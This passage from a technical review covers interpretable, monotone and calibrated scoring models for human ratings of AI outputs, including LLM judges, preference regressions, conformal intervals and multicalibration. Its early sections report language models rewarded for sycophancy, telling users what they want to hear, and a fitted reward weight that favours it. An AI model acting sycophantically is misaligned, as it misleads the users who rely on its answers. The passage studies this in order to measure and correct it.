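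Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had to deal with this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, an early study of preference data. They examined whether human preferences encourage sycophancy, which here means telling users what they want to hear. They sampled 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 or 24 properties (the main text and appendix differ), such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used a Bayesian logistic regression, which estimates a probability distribution for each weight, to predict which answer people had preferred.

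The regression correctly predicted the preference in 71.3% of unseen pairs, compared with about 72% for a neural preference model with 52 billion parameters. No single property changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. But these effects add up, so five properties that would each raise the probability from 50% to 56% alone raise it to 77% together.

Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive properties. Sharma and colleagues measured it with two features, one for stated beliefs and one for implied beliefs. The two estimated weights had a correlation of −0.3, the strongest of any pair, so they reported only the combined effect. The overlap was mild, since a correlation of this size enlarges the standard errors by only about 5% under the formula above. Reporting the combined effect is a good rule when the overlap is severe.

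They also refitted the model with a sixth of the data left out, and with one feature removed at a time. Agreement was always among the strongest predictors, but assertiveness ranked higher in some of these fits. It is therefore safer to conclude from these data that people reward agreement than that they reward it more than any other feature.

### Equally accurate models with different stories

Additive models are more flexible than weighted sums, and the choice of fitting method can change the effects a reader sees in them. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) fitted generalised additive models to ten datasets with several algorithms. One dataset recorded whether 6,172 defendants in Florida reoffended. An algorithm that improved each feature's curve in turn found a clear effect of race. A greedy version, which at each step updated the feature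 that reduced the error most, found almost none. Their prediction errors were nearly the same, at 0.586 and 0.589. For length of stay, one method produced a flat line and another a steep rise, again with similar accuracy.

Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to correlated features. A greedy algorithm can assign the effect of race to a correlated feature, such as postcode, so the race curve looks flat even though the predictions still differ by race. Greedy fitting can also neglect features that matter only for a few cases. Removing race from the first model raised the overall error by 0.1%, but raised the error for Asian defendants by 6%, although that figure is very uncertain because there were only 31 of them. A scoring model could neglect a harmlessness score in the same way if it matters for only a handful of outputs.

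Reading the curves is still worthwhile because it can expose mistakes in the data. In hospital records, two of the algorithms found a sudden dip in the risk of death where a blood-oxygen measure was exactly 332. Doctors had usually skipped this measurement in healthier patients, and someone had filled the gaps with the average, 332. A third algorithm, which fits smooth curves, missed the dip and distorted the curve around it. A scoring model would show a similar kink if the software entered a clarity score of 3 whenever the judge failed to return a number.

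A developer can find out which of the model's learned shapes to trust by fitting it with several algorithms and on several random subsets of the data. Shapes that appear every time probably reflect patterns in the data. They may still be poor evidence of people's reasons, because all the fits share the same features and gaps.

### Finding the features in the data

A list of criteria written in advance can omit something that raters care about. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for features with a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that represents each text as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. It reports that a small number of features that people can understand account for most of the signal across seven preference datasets. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, put the number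 at 5 to 10 for each of six datasets.

The method separates what a dataset can measure from what its raters prefer, a distinction missing from the harmlessness result. If the paired answers never differ in harmfulness, the data cannot show how raters feel about harm. Preferences also vary with the source. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users like informality and jokes, while the raters behind two other datasets dislike them. Users of Chatbot Arena (then called LMArena) tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Correcting the labels of the harmful examples there improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance. A weight on humour therefore reflects one group of raters in one setting, and a developer who uses the model elsewhere may need to reverse the weight's sign.

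Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin's *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* uses an LLM to compare pairs of texts and name how they differ. A statistical model then turns these differences into a score for each text on each feature. The paper applies this method to a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind, to predict which of two replies did so.

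| Features | Number | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Designed by hand in earlier research | 3,205 | 63.75 |
| Discovered in the data, reliable ones only | 16 | 62.13 |
| Proposed by an LLM that saw no data | 16 | 61.25 |
| Length of the reply | 1 | 59.25 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 3.4 points. Sixteen readable features predict about as accurately as thousands, so a model can be transparent without losing much accuracy. But a list that an LLM wrote without seeing any of the debates is about as accurate too, and counting words is only slightly less accurate. Accuracy therefore can't show which list contains the reasons people changed their minds.

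### Changing the weights

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, used a much longer list. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 rubric items, then kept 89 that varied enough in their experiments or that they planned to adjust. An answer's score is a weighted sum of these items. To find the weights, the researchers had a language model read the constitution and rank candidate answers, then fitted an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to the rankings. The weights therefore describe a language model's preferences rather than people's. The researchers repeated the procedure with Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B.

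For Gemma, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. It was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. The positive weight doesn't prove that Gemma favors sycophantic answers, because with 89 overlapping items and about 800 rankings, it could easily reflect another item. But whatever the reason, a more sycophantic answer gets a higher score when the other items are fixed, and a developer who plans to train on the score can see this before training starts.

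Gaebler and colleagues then changed selected weights, picked the highest-scoring candidate answer for each prompt, and trained the language models on those answers. Penalising sycophancy made all three models' ratings of a text depend less on whether the user claimed to like it, even for a type of text absent from the training data. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones made the models' answers to political questions more conservative, with little effect on harmfulness. Raising the weight on helpfulness made the models more helpful but also more harmful, and made some of them, particularly Gemma, more liberal.

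The researchers also fitted a version that allowed no negative weight on desirable behaviour and no positive weight on undesirable behaviour. It left the weights on the two items about political arguments unconstrained. This version gave similar results, so the constraint did little harm here. These experiments are good evidence that changing a weight can have predictable effects, but they used fixed sets of candidates designed to vary in the relevant behaviours, and only one training run per setting.

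Information the features omit can matter as much as the weights. In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues altered the preference data to favour job recommendations that fit gender stereotypes. Neural reward models learned the bias and passed it on to language models trained with them. The rubric-based score mostly didn't, because its item on discrimination measures whether gender changes the recommendation, but not which gender benefits.

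### Does the opacity just move into the features?

A sceptic can object that these methods make only the last step of scoring readable. A weight of 0.25 on clarity is easy to understand, but the clarity score comes from a language model with billions of parameters that nobody can read. Automatically discovered features make the problem worse, because a language model also names them. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), GPT-4o looks at texts that activate a feature and writes a description. It described one feature as "structured, analytical content related to calculations, programming, or mathematical reasoning". That description doesn't show whether the feature responds to sound mathematics or merely to equations.

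The objection is correct about transparency but not about predictability, because a developer can test whether a feature measures what its name says without reading the network behind it. A clarity score, for example, should change when clarity changes and stay the same when only other qualities change. A neural reward model's single score isn't tied to a specific quality in this way, so there is less to test.

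Arnaudo and colleagues tested this on 200 synthetic job application letters with 16 target properties, such as years of experience, that were almost uncorrelated with one another. Their pairwise method produced 21 features that together tracked all 16 properties, and 16 of those features tracked exactly one. GPT-5.4 read all the letters at once and proposed 21 features of its own, which missed three properties, and only 13 of them tracked exactly one. Features tied to one property had an average correlation of 0.09 with the other properties under the pairwise method and 0.11 for GPT-5.4. Chance alone produces correlations of about 0.06 in samples of this size, so the excess correlation is small in both cases. Real outputs are harder to work with because good properties tend to occur together, so a feature can seem to measure one property when it actually measures another.

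### Editing one property at a time

Editing breaks those natural correlations. The developer takes a real output, changes one property, and has every judge score both versions. People then compare the versions to confirm that nothing else of importance changed. Because a judge's score can vary from run to run, the developer also scores some unedited outputs twice to see how much movement is noise. The result is a table with a row for each edit and a column for each feature. These invented numbers show the average changes for answers like the file-recovery reply:

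| Edit | Correctness | Clarity | Length (hundreds of words) | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the command with a wrong one | −2.4 | −0.6 | 0 | −1.95 |
| Run all the steps together in one sentence | −0.5 | −1.6 | 0 | −0.78 |
| Add 100 words of accurate background | +0.2 | −0.3 | +1 | −0.18 |

The last column follows from the formula's weights. From the formula alone, a reader would expect the run-on sentence to lower the score by 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4 points. The actual drop is nearly twice as large because the correctness judge also gives the answer a lower score, and correctness has three times the weight of clarity. A small unintended change in a heavily weighted feature can affect the score more than the intended change does.

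The test needs only 550 texts, made up of 50 outputs and ten edits of each, or 5,500 scores from ten judges. If the change in a score varies between outputs with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average change over 50 outputs has a standard error of 0.07, which is small enough to detect the leaks in the table.

Some criteria require a different edit. An answer that praises a poem may be sycophantic or sincere, and the text alone doesn't show which. For such items, Gaebler and colleagues remove the user's opinion from the prompt, have the language model answer again, and let the judge compare the two answers. If the praise was sincere, the new answer should give the same verdict on the poem.

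An edit can affect features other than the one it targets. A wrong command, for example, may make an explanation less coherent, so some change in other features is legitimate, and the developer can distinguish this from a leak only through the human comparison. The results apply only to the kinds of outputs and edits tested, and the developer has to repeat the test when a judge model or its prompt changes.

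If people also rate both versions, the same edits can test whether the function explains their ratings. Suppose people deduct 0.8 points for the run-on sentence. The function predicts this change almost exactly, but its weight on clarity is misleading. People deduct 0.5 points for each point of lost clarity, twice what the weight suggests. The prediction is accurate only because the correctness judge also lowered its score, even though the edit didn't make the answer less correct.

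Sharma and colleagues ran an experiment with people that comes close to this. For each of 266 misconceptions, crowd-workers chose between an answer that corrected the user's mistake and a persuasive one that agreed with it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. This is consistent with the regression, in which agreement and truthfulness both made an answer more likely to win, because the two answers differed in both properties. The crowd-workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so the experiment doesn't measure how much people reward agreement with their own views.

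## What calibrated uncertainty means and how to obtain it

A reader who understands every weight in the file-recovery formula knows why it predicts a rating of 4.5, but not whether the actual rating could easily be 2. A scoring model can give its uncertainty as a probability, such as a 70% chance that people will approve of an answer, or as an interval that should contain the human rating. Developers can test both on ratings they did not use to build the model.

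### Calibration, accuracy and sharpness

Calibration is a property of probabilities. Let Y be 1 if a person approves of an answer and 0 otherwise. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, call a model f calibrated if, for every probability p that it gives,

P(Y = 1 | f(x) = p) = p

When a scoring model is calibrated, people approve of 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% chance of approval. The equivalent for intervals is coverage, the share of human judgements that fall inside them. For 90% intervals, coverage should be 90%.

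Neither property makes a model useful. On a five-point scale, an interval from 1 to 5 always contains the rating. A useful model also needs sharpness, which means narrow intervals or probabilities close to 0 or 1. Suppose people approve of 90% of answers to easy questions and 30% of answers to hard ones, and half the questions are easy. The table compares three models:

| Model | Prediction, easy | Prediction, hard | Squared calibration error | Remaining variance | Mean squared error |
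|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Calibrated and sharper | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Overconfident | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The remaining variance is the average variance of Y among answers with the same predicted probability. Detommaso and colleagues explain that the mean squared error is the sum of the two columns before it.

The constant model is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish good answers from bad ones because it makes the same prediction for all of them. Good calibration, such as LLM-Rubric achieves with simulated users, therefore doesn't prove that a model can make that distinction. Low error doesn't prove calibration either, since the overconfident model is miscalibrated but much more accurate than the constant one.

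### How confident LLM judges are

An LLM judge's own probabilities tend to be too high. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi tested whether these probabilities predict how often a judge agrees with most people about which of two answers is better. They grouped the judge's choices by the probability it assigned to them, measured the gap in each group between the average probability and the rate of agreement, and averaged the gaps. GPT-4-turbo agreed with people in 72.4% of comparisons from AlpacaEval, a collection of chatbot answers, and its average gap was 21.7 percentage points. If it was overconfident in every group, the average probability it assigned was about 94%. Asking the judge to state its confidence as a number gave almost the same gap.

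Their remedy is to prompt the judge five times, each time with five examples of a different person's preferences, and average the probabilities. This reduced the gap to 9.5 points on AlpacaEval, and from 19.6 to 3.9 points on summaries of Reddit posts. However, using random labels on the examples still reduced the gaps to 11.3 and 7.9 points. About three quarters or more of the improvement therefore didn't depend on real preferences, and probably came from averaging over varied prompts.

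A judge can also abstain when its confidence is low. *Trust or Escalate* uses human labels to choose a confidence threshold above which the judge's agreement with people should reach a target. With a target of 90% on the Reddit summaries, three judges of increasing strength together decided 55.7% of the comparisons and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. The paper calls the share of comparisons decided "coverage", which is different from the coverage of an interval. The procedure assumes that agreement rises with confidence. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found that this isn't always true and trained a separate network to rank the judge's decisions by how likely people are to agree with them.

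### Four sources of uncertainty

A scoring model's prediction can be uncertain for four reasons, and each calls for a different response:

- **Disagreement among people.** Different people give the same answer different ratings. More training data measures this spread more accurately but doesn't reduce it.
- **Limited training data.** Another sample of ratings would have produced different weights. This uncertainty shrinks as the number of ratings grows.
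- **Noise in the features.** An LLM judge may give the same answer a 4 on one run and a 3 on the next. Averaging several runs reduces this variation but doesn't correct a mistake that the judge repeats every time, such as overlooking a command that wipes the disk.
- **Distance from the support.** The data may contain no answers with a similar combination of features.

The relative size of these sources of uncertainty depends on what the model predicts. Suppose disagreement between individuals has a variance of 0.5, as among the four raters in the earlier example, and limited data adds 0.02. If the correctness score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4, multiplying by its weight of 0.75 gives 0.3 points, or a variance of 0.09. The total variance is 0.61, so the typical error in predicting one person's rating is 0.78 points. Perfect features and unlimited data would reduce it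 only to 0.71. If the model instead predicts the average rating of ten people, disagreement contributes only 0.05, the typical error is 0.4 points, and noise in the features becomes the largest source of uncertainty.

A developer who measures errors on unseen outputs doesn't need to add up these three parts, because the errors already include them. But those errors provide little information about outputs outside the support, such as the correct but very unclear answers missing from the toy table.

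### Predicting a distribution and recalibrating it

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.50 and 0.30 to the ratings 1 to 4. The range from 3 to 4 has a probability of only 0.80, so a 90% interval must also include 2, which raises the probability to 0.95. The interval is only as accurate as the probabilities, and a flexible model fitted to a few hundred ratings is often overconfident.

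Isotonic recalibration applies isotonic regression to the predicted probabilities. The developer keeps some human judgements out of the fitting, groups them by predicted probability, calculates the share of approvals in each group and pools neighbouring groups whose shares are in the wrong order. With equally large groups, an example looks like this:

| Predicted probability | Observed share | Recalibrated probability |
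|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Some differences between answers disappear, but a monotone model stays monotone.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reports that isotonic recalibration memorised its calibration data when the combined scores of several judges took only a few distinct values. It recommends beta calibration, which fits a smooth curve with three numbers, with a penalty on large values. When less than about 30% of the data is available for calibration, it recommends Platt scaling instead, which fits an S-shaped curve with only two numbers.

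*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used 300 expert-panel scores of AI diagnoses and 30 of hospital diagnoses to recalibrate three LLM judges that were too strict. Recalibration removed the average difference from the experts' scores but also compressed the range of scores, because the low scores rose while the maximum stayed at 5. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), isotonic regression brought three language models' label distributions closer to those of people but moved a fourth model's slightly further away.

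Some papers use "calibration" to mean matching the overall distribution of human ratings. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) replaces a judge's score at, say, the 30th percentile of its scores with the 30th-percentile human rating. The paper compares 17 correction methods on five datasets with four judges. Fourteen significantly reduced error relative to the uncorrected scores, and the paper's own method, percentile matching, reproduced the human distribution best.

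However, reproducing the distribution of human ratings can make individual predictions less accurate. If a judge's scores have the same mean and variance s² as the human ratings, and their correlation is r, the mean squared error is 2s²(1 − r). At r = 0.5 this equals s², no better than always predicting the average rating. Fitting a straight line that predicts ratings from scores would reduce the error to 0.75s², but the predictions would vary less than people's ratings do. Subasic and colleagues report a median rank correlation of 0.494, so this trade-off probably matters in their data. Percentile matching is useful for estimating how many answers people would rate 5, but not for predicting the rating of a particular answer.

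### Bayesian models and Gaussian processes

Bayesian models, such as Sharma and colleagues' regression on preference data, represent the uncertainty that comes from limited data. To predict a rating, the developer draws many sets of weights from the model's probability distribution, calculates a prediction from each and adds random variation for disagreement between people. The spread of the results gives an interval. But if the model is a weighted sum, every draw assumes a straight-line relationship between each input and the rating, so the interval doesn't account for a possible curve in the true relationship.

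A Gaussian process makes weaker assumptions about the shape of the scoring function. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) describes it as a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. The developer chooses a kernel, which determines how strongly the scores of two outputs are correlated before the model has seen any ratings. The correlation is usually higher when the outputs have more similar features.

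Suppose a score has a variance of 1 before any ratings, a rating has a noise variance of 0.25, and the correlation between a new answer and the only rated answer is k. The remaining variance of the new answer's score is

1 − k² / (1 + 0.25)

This is 0.20 for an answer with the same features (k = 1), 0.71 for a moderately similar one (k = 0.6) and 1 for an unrelated one (k = 0). Uncertainty therefore grows as features move away from the data. The kernel determines how quickly it grows, so a kernel that assumes scores change too slowly will produce overconfident predictions for unusual answers.

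Gaussian processes can also learn from pairwise preferences. They link each preference to the difference between two hidden scores, much as Bradley–Terry does. The exact distribution over the scores is then no longer normal, so fitting needs approximations or repeated sampling. Benavoli and Azzimonti point out that developers can use the model's uncertainty to choose which comparison to ask people about next.

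Riihimäki and Vehtari (2010) added monotonicity to Gaussian processes by using virtual observations of the slope. The developer chooses a set of points and specifies that the function rises with the constrained feature at each one. *Automatic monotonicity detection for Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes the method, in which each virtual observation has a likelihood of Φ(slope / ν), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The likelihood is close to 1 for clearly positive slopes and close to 0 for clearly negative ones, and a smaller ν makes the rule stricter. Expectation propagation then approximates the resulting distribution over functions.

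According to *Featuremetric benchmarking* (2025), adding M virtual points to N ratings increases the computation from the order of N³ to (N + M)³. Adding 500 points to 2,000 ratings therefore roughly doubles the computation.

The constraint can also reduce uncertainty. *Bayesian Modeling with Gaussian Processes using the GPstuff Toolbox* (2012) gives an example in which a model of death rates assumes that mortality rises with age. The constraint reduces uncertainty overall and has its clearest effect at high ages, where there are few observations. This helps a scoring model if the constraint is true, but a false constraint makes its scores both wrong and overconfident where there are few ratings to reveal the mistake.

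The guarantee is also weaker than a lattice's. *Fast Gaussian Processes under Monotonicity Constraints* (2025) explains that the method imposes the constraint only at the virtual points and relies on smoothness between them. *Data-Driven Prediction and Control of Hammerstein-Wiener Systems with Implicit Gaussian Processes* (2025) adds that no such method can ensure that every function drawn from a Gaussian process is monotone, because the process is unbounded. A developer who has promised users that a better correctness score never lowers the result would have to check the final prediction function separately.

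### Quantiles that cannot cross

A quantile model predicts the limits of an interval directly. The quantile at level τ is the value that a rating falls below with probability τ, so the quantiles at 0.05 and 0.95 enclose a 90% interval. To learn them, the developer replaces squared error with the pinball loss. For a rating y and a prediction q,

loss = τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q

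At τ = 0.95, the loss is 0.95 for predicting one point too low and 0.05 for predicting one point too high. The average loss is therefore lowest when 5% of ratings exceed the prediction.

If the developer fits each quantile level separately, the curves can cross, so the lower limit of an interval can be above its upper limit. *Estimation of Non-Crossing Quantile Regression Process with Deep ReQU Neural Networks* (2022) describes an older remedy that sorts the predicted quantiles after fitting. The paper's own method averages the pinball loss over all levels and adds a penalty for crossing.

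Another solution is to make τ an input to the model and require the output to be monotone in it. In *Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression*, Narayan and colleagues do this with deep lattice networks, which can be monotone in chosen features at the same time. A small example for ratings from 1 to 4, with correctness c between 0 and 1, is

q(c, τ) = 1 + 2c + 2τ − cτ

For a fully wrong answer, the 90% interval runs from 1.1 to 2.9, and for a fully correct one it runs from 3.05 to 3.95. Raising τ from 0 to 1 adds 2 − c, which is at least 1, so the quantiles can't cross. Raising c from 0 to 1 adds 2 − τ, so both ends of the interval rise with correctness.

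Requiring monotonicity at every quantile is stricter than requiring it only of the average. It means that the probability of a rating above any given level never falls as the feature rises. This is plausible for correctness but not for creativity, since a more daring poem may get more ratings of 5 and also more ratings of 1. For creativity, a developer could constrain the average or median and leave the outer quantiles unconstrained.

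A model whose quantiles never cross can still have the wrong coverage. For example, its 90% intervals might contain only 80% of new ratings.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction takes any fitted scoring model and uses its errors on unseen outputs to construct intervals. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. Fit the scoring model without using the 99 cases.
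2. Predict the human rating of each case and record the size of the error.
3. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90.
4. For each new output, add this error to the prediction for the upper limit and subtract it for the lower limit.

If the 90th smallest error is 0.8 on a scale from 1 to 4, the interval is 1.6 points wide, about half the scale. A prediction of 2.5 gives an interval from 1.7 to 3.3, which contains the whole-number ratings 2 and 3.

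The method works because, if the new output comes from the same population as the 99 cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. More generally, for a permitted failure rate α and n cases, the method takes the error in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. The guarantee holds even for a poor scoring model, whose larger errors produce wider intervals. But it requires exchangeability, meaning that the order of the calibration and new cases carries no information. This condition fails if the new outputs come from a different kind of system.

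The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. The coverage from any one set varies around that average, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for 99 cases and about 1 point for 999 cases.

In this basic version, every interval has the same width before the developer cuts it off at the ends of the scale. Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) starts with the limits L and U from a quantile model and measures the error as

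max(L − y, y − U)

which is negative when the rating y lies inside the interval. The method then takes the same position in the sorted list and widens every interval by that amount at both ends, or narrows it if the amount is negative. If the limits are 2.6 and 3.5 and the correction is 0.2, the new interval runs from 2.4 to 3.7. Monotone limits stay monotone because the correction is the same for all outputs.

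### When average coverage hides failures

Suppose 95% of outputs are ordinary answers and 5% are of a rare type, such as answers in an unusual language. If the intervals contain 94% of ratings for the ordinary answers and only 14% for the rare ones, average coverage is

0.95 × 94% + 0.05 × 14% = 90%

The conformal guarantee holds even though the intervals are nearly worthless for the rare type. Developers therefore have to check coverage for each type of output they care about, and they can also calibrate each type separately. Among 1,000 calibration cases, about 50 would be of the rare type, so the 46th smallest error among those cases would give a 90% interval for that type.

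Calibrating probabilities within groups becomes difficult when the groups overlap, as when one answer is long, about medicine and in Spanish. Multicalibration requires the probabilities to be calibrated within each of a list of groups, even if they overlap. Detommaso and colleagues show why this is needed with the example of a model that is underconfident about the capitals of US states and overconfident about academic citations. The two errors can cancel, so the model can appear calibrated overall.

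Their basic algorithm divides predictions into levels and compares predicted and observed probabilities for every combination of level and group. It finds the combination with the largest error, weighted by its share of the data, shifts those predictions by the average error, and repeats. The algorithm stops when

group's average squared calibration error < α / group's share of the data

for every group, which takes fewer than 4/α² rounds. Here α is a tolerance that the developer chooses. The right-hand side shows why multicalibration is only a partial remedy. With α = 0.0025, the typical calibration error for a group containing all the data must be below 5 percentage points, but for a group with 5% of the data it can be as high as 22 points.

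Rare groups also lead to overfitting, because few cases may share both a group and a predicted probability. Detommaso and colleagues reduce this by applying the same correction to all predictions in a group that fall below or above a given level. The developer still has to name the groups in advance, and no correction can help a group with no human judgements.

The corrections can also break monotonicity. Suppose the algorithm raises predictions of 0.6 for medical answers to 0.75 but leaves predictions of 0.7 alone. If a medical answer's correctness improves enough to raise the original model's prediction from 0.6 to 0.7, the corrected prediction falls from 0.75 to 0.7. A developer who needs both monotonicity and calibration within groups has to restore the monotonicity constraint and then check calibration within the groups again.

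### Conformal studies of LLM judges

*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of interval results. It used 1,600 news summaries from the SummEval dataset, 1,400 dialogue summaries, and four sets of about 200 texts with step-by-step reasoning. The input features were the judge's log probabilities for the scores 1 to 5, and the intervals were meant to contain 90% of human ratings. For summaries, the target was the average rating from three people.

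The table shows two of the paper's nine methods, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B as the judge. R2CCP divides the rating scale into bins and predicts a probability for each bin. Each figure is an average over 30 random splits of the data into calibration and test halves.

| Ratings | Width, R2CCP | Coverage, R2CCP | Width, CQR | Coverage, CQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, consistency | 0.69 | 90.4% | 1.16 | 93.9% |
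| SummEval, coherence | 2.30 | 90.1% | 2.67 | 92.5% |
| SummEval, fluency | 0.89 | 90.1% | 1.31 | 93.0% |
| SummEval, relevance | 2.00 | 89.8% | 2.13 | 91.1% |
| Reasoning, CosmosQA | 2.94 | 87.0% | 3.48 | 96.7% |
| Reasoning, DROP | 2.29 | 86.4% | 3.83 | 96.4% |
| Reasoning, e-SNLI | 1.85 | 87.9% | 2.97 | 96.4% |
| Reasoning, GSM8K | 1.88 | 85.3% | 3.46 | 95.6% |

The 1-to-5 scale spans four points, so even the R2CCP intervals for coherence and relevance cover half of it or more. On DROP, the CQR interval covers almost the whole scale.

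The lower bound in the conformal guarantee holds for any calibration set large enough to give a finite interval, and random splitting makes the cases exchangeable. Sheng and colleagues suggest that coverage often fell below 90% on the reasoning texts because the datasets were small, but chance should move an average over 30 splits by only about one point. Another method, CHR, reached only 72% to 82% with the same judge, so the procedure probably departed from the conditions of the guarantee. This would happen, for instance, if the same cases were used both to fit the interval model and to measure its errors.

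Moving the limits of each interval to the nearest possible ratings raised R2CCP's coverage on the reasoning texts to between 87% and 92%, with almost no change in average width. Many ratings had been just outside the original intervals.

The narrow intervals for consistency and fluency don't show that the judges assess these criteria well. GPT-4o mini's raw fluency scores had a mean squared error of 3.91. The midpoints of its R2CCP intervals reduced that error to 0.44, but their rank correlation with human ratings was just 0.33. The interval model had mainly learned that people give these summaries high ratings for fluency. Comparing these intervals with intervals around a constant prediction would show how much the judge's scores contributed.

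Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, tested 240 SummEval outputs and got nearly the opposite result for fluency. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, their 90% prediction sets contained an average of 4.99 of the five possible ratings, compared with an interval width of 0.92 points for the same judge and criterion in Sheng and colleagues' R2CCP results. Gupta and Kumar centred each set on the judge's raw score, so if the judge consistently scores two points too low, the set must be very wide to include the human rating. Much of the width comes from an offset that recalibration would remove, though Gupta and Kumar may still be right to conclude that the judge can't grade fluency reliably.

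Across four judges and four criteria, the prediction sets had coverage between 92.8% and 100%, and the average set contained between 2.82 and 4.99 ratings. Set size has been proposed as a sign of how far to trust an individual score. For a given judge and criterion, however, one threshold applies to every summary, so set size depends only on the judge's score. With a threshold of two points, a score of 3 gives a set of all five ratings and a score of 5 gives a set of three. Set size mostly distinguishes hard criteria from easy ones. Its correlation with actual error was 0.58 over all the data, but only 0.34, 0.16, 0.15 and −0.01 within the four criteria.

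Combining judges could in principle narrow the intervals. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) proposes taking a weighted average of several judges' interval limits, then correcting the result on a separate calibration set. But its single-judge results are identical to those of Sheng and colleagues, even though it describes a different division of the data. Its multi-judge results are close to the plain average of the single-judge ones. For CQR on consistency, for example, the three judges' widths average 1.10 and the reported combined width is 1.09. With CHR, combined coverage on the reasoning texts was only 71% to 79%, which the final correction should have raised to about 90%. The paper therefore adds no independent evidence that combining judges helps.

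Two other studies extend the method beyond single texts. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) tested judges that assess answers about images. With R2CCP, one judge's intervals reached 90.0% coverage with an average width of 3.05 points. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) constructed intervals for the Elo ratings of 116 chatbots. Replacing a judge's hard choices with soft scores reduced the median width from 580 to 117 points, and the narrower intervals contained 92% of the reference ratings. A gap of 117 Elo points corresponds to winning 66% of comparisons, so these intervals can separate strong chatbots from weak ones but not close competitors.

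### Combining monotonicity with calibrated uncertainty

No published study appears to have fitted a monotone scoring model to human judgements of AI outputs and then measured the calibration of its probabilities or the coverage of its intervals. Subasic and colleagues used monotone corrections and human ratings, but they measured errors and how closely distributions matched. Sheng and colleagues measured coverage without a monotone constraint.

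*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) comes close in another way. Its recommended method combines a judge's score with response length in a flexible first-stage model, applies isotonic regression to the result, and carries the uncertainty of this correction into its final estimates. The isotonic step ensures the final score never falls as the first-stage result rises. But the first-stage result can fall as the judge's score rises, so the complete model isn't necessarily monotone in the judge's score.

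A model can be both monotone and calibrated, because a conformal correction shifts the limits of its prediction intervals by a constant. A developer with 1,000 rated outputs could fit one model with the monotone constraint and one without it on 600 outputs, calibrate both on another 200, and compare them on the remaining 200. With 200 test cases, measured coverage has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a serious failure overall but not in a group that makes up 5% of the outputs.

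## Combinations of features with little or no data

A rubric with nine questions and four possible answers to each has 4⁹ = 262,144 combinations of answers. LLM-Rubric, which is about that size, was trained on 250 conversations. Even 10,000 rated outputs could include at most 4% of the combinations, so a scoring model often has to predict the rating of an output whose combination of answers doesn't appear in the rated data.

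Many combinations hardly ever occur, so the raw count exaggerates the problem. A better measure is the share of new outputs whose combination is missing from the data. The standard Good–Turing method estimates this share as the fraction of rated outputs whose combination occurs exactly once. If 600 of 1,000 rated outputs each have a combination that no other rated output has, about 60% of new outputs of the same kind will have a combination missing from the data.

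### Gaps, edges and features that move together

A gap inside the range of the data is the easiest case. If the data contain rated answers with correctness scores of 2 and 4 but none with 3, any reasonable curve between those scores will be roughly right.

Predictions are riskier for outputs whose combination of features the data doesn't cover, and these outputs are easy to overlook. In the toy table of five answers, two have a correctness score of 5 and one has a clarity score of 2, but none has both. Software that only compares each feature with its own minimum and maximum would not flag an answer with both scores.

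Features that always vary together cause a different problem, because the developer can't tell from the data how much each one matters. Suppose each answer in the data has a correctness score c equal to its completeness score m. The formulas c, m and (c + m)/2 then fit equally well. But for an answer that is correct but badly incomplete, with c = 5 and m = 1, they predict 5, 1 and 3. All three are monotone, so the monotonicity constraint doesn't help the developer choose between them, and neither does more data in which c equals m.

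### The limits that monotonicity sets

Monotonicity alone limits the score f(x) of a combination x that nobody has rated. The score must be at least the highest score among rated combinations that are no better than x on any criterion, and at most the lowest score among rated combinations that are no worse than x on any criterion.

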